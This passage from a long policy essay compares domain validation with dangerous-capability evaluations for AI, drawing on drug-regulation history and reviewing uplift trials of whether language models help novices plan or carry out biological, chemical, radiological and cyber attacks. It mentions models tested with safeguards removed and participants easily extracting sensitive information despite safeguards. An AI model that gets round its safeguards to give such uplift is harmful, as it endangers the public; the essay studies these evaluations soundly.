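In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) gives the engineering version of the argument. She borrows a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in rain, so its makers have to state which conditions they mean before anyone can judge its safety.

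Khlaaf would have the description of an AI system cover its application, its users and the people it affects, the parts that could fail or be attacked, the groups it might harm most, and the data and other assets at stake. Assessors would then list the hazards within the limits set by that description and rate each by probability and severity. She argues that without such limits the risk of a general model is "intractable" to evaluate, because the model has too many applications. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no standard way to certify a generic vehicle.

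Suppose a model miscopies one number in a thousand. These errors hardly matter when the model summarises restaurant reviews, but one could kill someone when the model copies drug doses. An average risk over all the model's uses wouldn't help a restaurant guide or a hospital. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of drug regulation. It says that FDA-style review suits applications best. For base models, the general models on which applications are built, it sees "potentially intractable challenges", such as identifying all possible harms in advance. Drug regulators can judge whether a medicine works by an agreed measure, but makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test.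 AI Now suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for base models.

It would still require developers of base models, at a minimum, to document them, including their training data, so that others can evaluate the applications built on them. A hospital testing a triage product, for instance, would want to know whether its test cases were in the model's training data. The FDA's discussion paper proposes a voluntary version, in which developers would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could cite in their applications to the agency. But Innolitics notes that developers have little incentive to take part.

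Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a model is harder to test when it has no set task. If a developer builds software to predict loan defaults, a tester knows what to measure and which inputs to include, and another tester can repeat the work. A general model has no obvious target, so testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning, which may not predict well how the model does in a real job. Wang and colleagues expect rules aimed at general models to be broad but shallow. The features that all uses of a model share are mostly technical, such as the amount of computing used to train it, and these predict harm poorly. The criticism applies to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order and in California's SB 53.

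### Misuse and the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a different argument, mainly about misuse. They point out that a phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary work email, because the harm is in the link or attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask is ordinary biology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email.

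The essay's argument supports domain validation less than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice from the argument's scope, and say that studying models makes sense for that problem. They think red-teaming can't establish whether a model is open to misuse, because every model is, but they still want testers to use it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as using a model to automate a complex cyberattack. AISI's Zero Energy test gave a warning of this kind about GPT-6.2 Astra.

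O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures belong at the model level and others at the level of the product or its setting. For example, leaving certain virology papers out of a model's training data would affect every product built on the model. The disagreement is partly about words. Whether harm occurs depends on the setting, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but a model that can find and exploit software flaws keeps that ability in each new setting, and evaluators can test for it before anyone has chosen a setting.

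### Whether a threat model can replace an intended use

Supporters of dangerous-capability evaluations can reply to Khlaaf that these evaluations do have a stated use, though not one the developer wants. A threat model specifies a user, a task and the conditions in which the user will attempt it. Jin and colleagues describe their attacker, who knows some science but has no laboratory, about as specifically as UpDoc's makers describe its patients. A capability threshold replaces the pass mark, but the reassuring result is for the model to fall below it.

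A threat model is a good answer to the claim that nobody can evaluate a general model, because it restores the target and scope that Wang and colleagues say are missing. Khlaaf is right that no test can cover the total risk of such a model. But evaluators don't have to measure total risk to find out whether a model helps a novice grow a virus, just as the FDA doesn't have to know everything a language model might say before it clears UpDoc.

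Khlaaf thinks threat modelling is a poor way to find the harms an AI system might cause. Security engineers use it to protect a system from outsiders, whereas safety engineers want to protect people from the system. Evaluators of frontier models, however, use "threat model" to describe an attacker using the AI against other people rather than attacking the AI itself. Khlaaf would probably call this a hazard with a malicious user, and she accepts that a threat can be a type of hazard. Her point still matters for harms without an attacker, such as a nurse misreading a triage score, which threat models don't cover.

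A more serious difference is that evaluators can't make attackers keep to the threats already ruled out. A maker that has validated three uses, by contrast, can sell its product for those three and design it to refuse others, and it can face penalties if it promotes a fourth. So a good result in domain validation can justify selling a product for a stated purpose, but a dangerous-capability evaluation can rule out only the hazard that someone thought to test.

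People overlook hazards. OpenAI built its test for attacks like the one on Hugging Face only after that attack. The EU similarly overlooked a hazard in ordinary use. Tobey and colleagues note that the AI Act treated general chatbots as a typical example of limited risk before it became clear how many people were using them as therapists. Testing based on an intended use or a threat model would not have revealed that problem, because the developers hadn't planned for people to use chatbots as therapists and the users weren't attackers.

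An incomplete list is probably less of a problem for catastrophes than for everyday harm. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people needs rare materials, unusual skills or access to critical systems, and specialists have studied these routes for decades. A threat model can therefore cover a fair share of the known routes to mass harm, although this is less true of a model acting by itself, as Barnett and Thiergart argue. Nobody could write a comparable list of a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, because the ways to give bad advice vary as much as the people who ask for it.

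### Validating one use at a time

Khlaaf, AI Now, and Wang and colleagues all favour regulating how an AI system is used. This works well when an organisation chooses a system for a particular job. A hospital, for example, can state that it wants to sort adult emergency patients by urgency, with a nurse checking each result, and test exactly that. If it later wants to use the system for children, it can run another test.

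Testing every use separately is expensive, though, and can duplicate work. Suppose a model tends to agree with users who are confidently wrong. A hospital, a law firm and a school might each discover this in their own trials, or only one of them might, and keep the result to itself. The developer could have found the fault once, before selling the model to any of them. It couldn't have said how much harm the fault would do in each place, but it could have told its customers to look for it. This is a reason to test general models for common faults as well as dangerous abilities, as long as nobody treats a good result as proof that the model is ready for a hospital.

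Validation is harder when a member of the public uses one chatbot for everything. In a single evening she might ask it to check a contract, explain a rash and help her daughter with algebra. No organisation has chosen the chatbot for any of these jobs, so there is no deployer to run a trial. The developer could study real conversations, find the most common and most dangerous uses, and validate those first. But if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and the validated uses account for 99% of them, a million conversations a day are still about something nobody has tested.

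Regulators could also base the duty to test on how people use a chatbot, whatever its developer says it is for. Luis Gil Abinader, of the patients' group Generation Patient, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Once enough people were asking a chatbot about insulin doses, a law might require its developer to show that the answers are safe or stop giving them. Developers would then no longer gain an advantage by making no health claims. But someone would have to monitor private conversations to enforce the law, and a developer that didn't want to pay for a trial could simply block the subject. That would make some patients safer but deprive others of the only advice they could get at night.

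## Must developers prove benefit, or only rule out hazards?

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials might let developers release new AI models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made a similar proposal in October. But an American drug company has to prove both that its drug is safe and that it works.

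A law could require an AI developer to show that its product's benefits are large enough to justify the risks, or only that certain harms are unlikely, whether or not the product is useful. Domain validation usually tests for benefits, while dangerous-capability evaluations usually test for hazards. The choice of requirement matters most when the evidence is poor, because it then determines whether a product can be sold after an uninformative study.

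### How drug law came to require both

*Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) reports that the first federal drug law, of 1906, let companies sell a drug without submitting any information and required the government to prove that a label was false. From 1912 the government could also act against false claims of a cure, but only if it proved that the seller meant to defraud. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, sold an extract of horsetail weed as a diabetes treatment. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found in his favour.

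In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poison, killed 107 people. The next year Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, though an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. The law didn't require proof that a drug worked, but the FDA sometimes demanded it for drugs against deadly diseases that already had a good treatment. Officials reasoned that a worthless drug was unsafe if patients took it instead of an effective one, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

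The law changed again in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it because the company had too little evidence of safety. Congress used the public alarm to require substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, although this requirement had little to do with thalidomide. Companies also couldn't sell a drug until the FDA had approved it. The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had allowed on safety alone since 1938 and found about a third ineffective.

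### AI Now's case for judging safety and benefit together

The AI Now Institute thinks AI policy has concentrated on risk and neglected efficacy. It argues that any AI product may do some harm, so a regulator has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the harm, and needs evidence of the benefits to do so. Drug regulators face the same choice when a more effective drug has worse side effects. The institute says red-teaming doesn't help AI regulators weigh benefits against harms, because red-teamers look only for risks and companies choose how to measure them.

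The AI Now Institute wants developers to explain what problem a product addresses and what good it does, without using profit or growth as the main measure. The people who buy an AI system are often not the people it affects. For example, a trial of hiring software that counted only the hours saved by the employer would miss the qualified applicants the software rejected. In an earlier memo, the institute said that efficacy testing could threaten the existence of some AI applications, because nobody has a sound method for confirming their supposed benefits.

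This argument is convincing for products like Idaho's benefit formula. A list of forbidden hazards would probably not have included setting disabled people's allowances from bad data, but the state would have had trouble showing that the formula worked.

Researchers on catastrophic risk have also borrowed from drug law, mainly to shift the burden of proving safety to developers. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that regulators could demand evidence that developers understand their systems and can keep risks below an acceptable level, instead of relying on the absence of clear evidence of danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments set the limits and require developers to demonstrate safety. Neither demand requires developers to show that a model is useful.

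### Useful and dangerous, harmless and useless

Proof of benefit can't replace a hazard test. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology companies because the model could find, and potentially exploit, software flaws. Suppose a randomised trial at those companies showed that security staff repaired twice as many flaws with the model. The result would prove a benefit, but it would also suggest that criminals with the model could find twice as many flaws to attack.

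Weighing benefit against harm is also harder for a frontier model than for a drug. A cancer patient gets both the drug's benefit and its side effects, and can refuse it, but the victims of an engineered epidemic might never have used the model that helped cause it. A regulator weighing benefit against harm would also have to multiply an enormous loss by an unknown probability. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities avoids that calculation, although whoever sets the limit still has to decide how much danger is tolerable.

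A hazard test can't replace proof of benefit either. A triage program that rated every patient as moderately urgent would pass every dangerous-capability evaluation, because it couldn't help anyone make a weapon or break into a network. But a hospital that relied on it would leave heart attack patients in the waiting room.

### What a weak study proves

The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains the logic of an ordinary drug trial. Researchers start from the null hypothesis that the drug is no better than a placebo, and they keep that assumption unless the data count strongly against it. They calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, and the drug succeeds only if the whole interval is above zero.

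A small trial produces a wide confidence interval for a drug's effect, which will often include zero even if the drug works. More than 30 trials tested beta blockers, a type of heart drug, in heart attack survivors, and only a few found a significant improvement in survival or another cardiovascular benefit. When a company must prove benefit, a weak study counts against its product, which gives it a reason to pay for a better study but also means that some good drugs fail.

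Most hazard tests have the opposite default. The developer passes unless testers find dangerous behaviour. A small or careless test finds less, so it helps the developer.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change someone's mind. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts or to 1 in 2,000. If testers try 520 prompts and get no harmful answers, Kaur's formula lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. If the possible rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower it to about 7%. Kaur therefore rejects the view that such benchmarks are worthless, because they can provide good evidence about common harms, though much less about rare ones.

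Some developers already take precautions when they lack evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra when it could not rule out that the model was Critical, before it had all the test results. But OpenAI was following its own policy and decided for itself how much evidence it needed.

### Reversing the default

A regulator could reverse the default by setting a non-inferiority margin before the study starts. This margin is the largest increase in harm the regulator will tolerate. Drug researchers mostly use such margins to compare a new drug with an existing one when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also applies them to "non-inferior safety", meaning that a treatment does not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable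 amount.

In a test of uplift, the null hypothesis would be that the model raises people's success rate at a dangerous task by the margin, M, or more. The developer would have to reject this by showing that the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase is below M. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a closely related method for uplift studies. They say researchers who find no significant difference shouldn't claim safety unless they can show that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

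Here is an example with invented numbers. Novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a weapon. Half have the model and half have only the internet. The regulator will accept the model only if it raises the success rate by less than 5 percentage points.

| People in each group | Success without the model | Success with it | Increase, in points (95% interval) | Usual test | Test against the margin |
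|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 20% | 10 (−5.5 to 25.5) | No significant uplift | Fails |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 0 (−2.6 to 2.6) | No significant uplift | Passes |
| 2,500 | 10% | 12% | 2 (0.3 to 3.7) | Significant uplift | Passes |

In the study with 40 people per group, the success rate doubled, but the developer could still report that it had found no significant uplift. The study would fail a test that used the margin, because its data are compatible with a 25-point increase. If the model gave no uplift, a study would need roughly 570 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing. Halving the margin would roughly quadruple that number. Vaccaro and colleagues say existing uplift studies have been too small.

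In the study with 2,500 people per group, the model almost certainly helps, but it passes because the help falls within the margin the regulator decided beforehand to tolerate.

### Choosing the margin

Drug regulators can often base a margin on earlier trials. When the FDA assessed reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, earlier trials had shown that the standard drug prevented at least 2.1 deaths per 100 patients. Officials decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of that benefit, so they set the margin at 1.05 extra deaths per 100.

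Nobody has comparable data on how much help to would-be attackers is tolerable. That amount depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one would do. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that might cause concern. In the invented trial, that would be a rise from 10% to 50%, a margin eight times as wide as the regulator's 5 points. A developer and a regulator could agree on the method and still disagree about which results count as safe.

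Regulators have used a margin for harm before. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) asked makers of new diabetes drugs to compare rates of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with those in a control group. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The FDA later proposed dropping this uniform requirement. An FDA official quoted by RAPS said companies following the earlier advice had shown that their new drugs did not cause excess risk of these events.

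An AI regulator could also relax a margin as evidence accumulates, but it shouldn't let developers finish the proof after release if the feared harm is a catastrophe. Diabetes researchers could count heart attacks directly, but an uplift trial measures success at a substitute task, so even a clear pass depends on the assumptions about proxies described earlier.

A margin also doesn't protect against careless research. The FDA warns that sloppiness can make two treatments look more alike than they are and so produce a false pass. The same would happen in an uplift trial if participants hardly used the model, or if the task was so hard that nobody in either group completed it. The European Medicines Agency's draft recommends including a third group, where ethical, to show whether the trial could have detected a difference. In an uplift trial, this group could be people taught by an expert.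 If they did no better than the people with only the internet, the regulator should disregard the trial's result.

### The benefit of a general tool

No developer could prove a benefit for every use of a general model, which is one reason critics such as AI Now prefer to test the products built on it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes that a regulator approve the model before it goes on the market and that sector agencies approve its uses according to their risk. A legislature could divide the burden of proof in the same way. The developer would only have to rule out hazards before releasing the model, while a company selling a medical product built on it would have to prove that the product benefits patients.

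AI Now also notes that the Federal Trade Commission can already ask a company to substantiate its public claims about its product, without an approval scheme. A developer that advertised its model as making lawyers 30% faster would need evidence of that speedup among lawyers. But, as with medical devices, a developer that made no specific claim would have little to prove.

### Lives lost to delay

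The most serious objection in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* is that excessive caution kills people. The FDA approved propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame the FDA when a drug it has approved harms someone, but seldom notice those who died waiting, whom the essay calls an "invisible graveyard". The essay adds that a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years from discovery to registration, while AI models are often released and replaced in 10 to 15 months.

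Most of those 10 to 15 years are not spent waiting for officials. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and by 2002 it aimed to review new drug applications within 10 months. Since 1987, FDA rules have allowed some people with life-threatening illnesses to take promising drugs while research continues. In 1992 the FDA formalised accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early signs such as a shrinking tumour if it later verifies the benefit. These changes don't excuse the earlier delays, but they show that a regulator can require proof of efficacy and still let some patients have a drug before that proof is complete.

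For AI, the delay depends on what developers must prove. OpenAI's hazard tests and added safeguards delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release by several weeks. A trial of whether a general model improves people's lives could easily take longer than the model stays in use. Large uplift trials would fall in between. Vaccaro and colleagues say these can take months, and suggest using earlier trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with new trials run as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. This would save time, but the prediction could fail when a regulator most needs it, for a model with a new kind of ability.

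The objection also depends on evidence of benefit. Researchers can estimate how many people died for lack of beta blockers only because trials showed that the drugs work. The essay says that any safety evaluation must account for delayed benefits, such as lives that faster diagnosis would have saved. To do that, a regulator would need to know how many lives the model's diagnoses save, and AI Now says this kind of evidence is missing.

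### Speech

The essay's legal objection is that AI tools produce and convey information, so the First Amendment gives them some protection. The essay compares requiring approval for them to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before anyone can hear it.

The FDA's power over drugs depends largely on controlling how companies market them. AI Now's memo suggests that controls on sale may be preferable because of the First Amendment. Such controls would restrict what a company sells rather than what it says about the product. But blocking the sale of a chatbot would also keep its writing from reaching the public, so a court might still object.

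The risk to free speech is probably greater if the law requires developers to prove that a general chatbot is beneficial, because officials would have to decide which answers are good for people, including answers about politics or religion. Testing whether a model can break into a computer network doesn't require that judgement. Biology is a harder case because the dangerous output may be a paragraph of text. Trump's June 2026 order avoids the problem because it makes review voluntary.

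## Randomised trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous things

The hypothetical uplift trial needed roughly 570 people in each group to have a good chance of showing that a model gave little help. Real uplift trials have been smaller, and the earliest studies used few of the methods that make clinical trials reliable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 studies of AI and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including the one it reports. In the first, a classroom exercise from 2023, chatbots gave non-scientists potentially dangerous information about biology. The exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much they would have found without AI.

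Testers then began to run randomised trials, as medical researchers do. RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar trial with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild improvement. In both trials, published in 2024, participants only had to write something down. A person who can write a plan may not be able to carry it out, so testers next put novices in a laboratory.

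### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025 to find out whether AI helps beginners with the kind of work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

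The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including some released during the trial. These models ran without safety classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. The second group could search, watch videos and read forums, but a firewall blocked AI tools. Everyone took the same four-hour lesson in using AI before being assigned to a group.

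The five tasks included handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The instructions gave a goal but no method. Participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and nobody was allowed to help them.

Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their main outcome, which was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Pre-registration stops researchers from measuring many outcomes and then announcing whichever came out best.

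The researchers also kept the staff judging the work from knowing who had used AI. Participants submitted samples under secret codes, two couriers with no part in the judging collected them, and the staff tested both groups' samples together. This mattered because the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the participants had finished, as they had supplied too little material for anyone to reach the original one. If they had known which samples came from which group, a reader could reasonably have suspected them of choosing a mark that gave the result they wanted.

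| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least as favourable to AI as the one observed, if AI makes no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. On the main outcome, the AI group did slightly worse.

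The significant result for growing cells is weaker evidence than it looks. The analysis leaves out people who dropped out or missed sessions, and having access to AI may have affected who stayed. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one result would look significant by chance.

Still, there were signs that AI helped. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group got that far. After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The estimate was that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may instead have lowered it. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 85%, but the researchers had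 not registered this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

### Too few successes

The trial's main weakness was that almost nobody completed the core tasks. Pilot work had suggested that 18.8% of people would complete them with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large if it was real.

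The trial had so few successes that two more in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group. This also left the trial with only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (an odds ratio of 2), where the odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. Doubling the odds would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 12%. If AI had that effect, a trial like this one would miss it almost two times out of three. Detecting it with 90% power would take about 440 people per group by the usual formula, nearly six times as many as Active Site had.

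An effect of that size could easily arise from small improvements. If a job has three independent stages and AI raises the chance of success at each from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%. Most people would still fail, and the Active Site trial would probably not have detected the increase.

The trial was still informative. The published counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. That range is too wide to meet the 5-point margin in the invented example, but it excludes the rise of more than 21 points that the planners had assumed. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that the result surprised most specialists and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

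The same researcher says the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Finding people who could run it was a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly cheap.

Even a well-powered trial would not show how much a given uplift increases real-world risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker also needs things the trial didn't measure, such as materials and a place to work, so risk need not rise in proportion to success in the laboratory.

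### A pilot at Los Alamos

One response to low statistical power is to stop trying to reach statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends this after a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had three days to get harmless bacteria to make a protein. All ten had the internet, and half also had OpenAI's o1 model.

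On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded. Specialists helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. With five people per group, only a near-complete split could have been statistically significant.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation for a formal test to make sense. They would prefer to watch people closely and record where they fail. In an earlier version of their set-up, for example, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, a problem that a count of successes and failures would have missed.

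They also want tasks that hardly anyone can complete without AI, since a trial can't detect help that nobody needed. Active Site's core tasks met that condition, but hardly anyone completed them with AI either. A useful task has to be too hard for most people without AI but possible for some people with it, and researchers can't be sure of finding one without expensive pilot studies. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. That would yield more data from each participant, but it would no longer measure whether anyone could do the whole job.

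Close observation is a good way to learn how AI helps or misleads people. It is less suited to deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a developer and a regulator could watch the same ten people and reach different conclusions. Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial with eight people. Gupta and colleagues list its result as no evidence of uplift, but a trial that small would probably show none even if the model helped a good deal.

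### Much larger effects on a screen

Trials done entirely at a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Active Site's participants used many of the same models. Almost 90% of participants with AI said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

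The ratio makes the novices sound more capable than they were. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so novices with AI were still usually wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared the novices with experts on four of the sets, and novices with AI did better on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less than the novices had.

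The study was also less tightly controlled than Active Site's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned. A few people found some of the questions online, and everyone knew whether they had AI. These flaws could have distorted the estimate, but they are unlikely to explain all of the fourfold difference.

Anthropic's planning trial of 2025 found smaller effects. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without Claude, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic reported these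 ratios without a statistical test. The groups were so small that one or two unusually able people could have produced much of the difference.

### Why the laboratory results are weaker

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on what specialists call tacit knowledge, meaning skills that text can't convey, such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing that they look unhealthy. Epoch AI, a research group, argued in 2025 that tests on a screen leave out these physical obstacles. Active Site's participants seem to have wanted demonstrations, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

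But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces from a collection before joining them together. People make that choice by working through the sequences on a computer, which requires no manual skill.

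In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who asked for materials seemed to have chosen correctly, but many had asked for several pieces that happened to include the right ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and four more used the wrong method of joining them. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded, 12 did. So the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, and bad advice from the models accounted for many of the other failures.

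The 41% probably overstates how well the other participants would have done with good advice. Those who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and the others might still have failed later. But the reanalysis changes what the trial implies about newer models, because better models would make little difference if poor manual skill had caused most of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect future trials to find more uplift.

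*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that lack of laboratory experience is a poor safeguard, because basic skills may be enough for some kinds of misuse. Active Site's results give this some support. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

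Novices also get less help from a model than it could give. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat the novices using them. Members of the public had the same trouble in the British experiment with medical scenarios. Forty percent of the Active Site participants with AI never uploaded a picture, although a model might have been able to identify the problem from one. But the participants who used AI most did not do better at growing cells, so simply encouraging people to use it more might not help.

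Another difference is that most of the screen tests asked separate questions, whereas Active Site required people to complete a series of tasks. A hacking trial suggests that this difference matters, because it found little overall uplift even though it took place on computers. RAND ran the trial with 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

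AI helped novices more with starting the work than with finishing it, as it seems to have done in the Active Site trial. However, half of the people given AI in this trial ran into refusals, so the results may understate what attackers could do with a model without safeguards.

A screen test can therefore show that a model's knowledge reaches novices, which a test of the model alone can't. It costs less than a laboratory trial, and a good score for novices is a reason to look further. But it can't show that those novices could do the physical work. A laboratory trial comes closer to showing this, and a positive result would be much more alarming. A null result shows only that the participants, with the models and time they had, did not gain enough for the trial to detect.

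### A rule for deciding what counts

Gupta and colleagues wanted to set a rule in advance for deciding whether a model helps enough to matter. They worked for Amazon, which makes AI models, and Nemesys Insights, a firm with expertise in terrorism and weapons. They recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science and had them write attack plans in the role of an attacker on a limited budget.

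Some people planned with the model and others without it. A third group planned without it on the first day, then used it on the second day to improve their plans. This design separated the model's effect on creating a plan from its effect on improving one. For at least one kind of weapon, the model significantly helped with one of these tasks and significantly hurt the other.

At least four experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Material uplift meant a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale in some aspect of the plans, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then retrained the model, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

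This trial led to a change in a model. It also shows that a model can give good instructions without providing uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, but the chemical plans did not show material uplift over the internet alone. Public sources may already have been good enough, or participants may not have used the advice.

The rule favours the developer when the results are unclear, a weakness it shares with most hazard tests. Some of the other thresholds also depend on thin evidence. For each kind of weapon, the researchers compared the experts' estimates of a plan's success with the share of past plots in which someone used the weapon. That share was 55% for chemical plots and 7% (three of 42) for radiological ones. Radiological plans' estimated chance of success averaged 23%, which exceeded their threshold but would have fallen far short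 of the chemical one.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so all the estimates of success are expert opinion. A laboratory trial avoids that problem for the tasks it includes, but it can't show whether an attacker would acquire the materials or escape notice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

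### Trials with newer models

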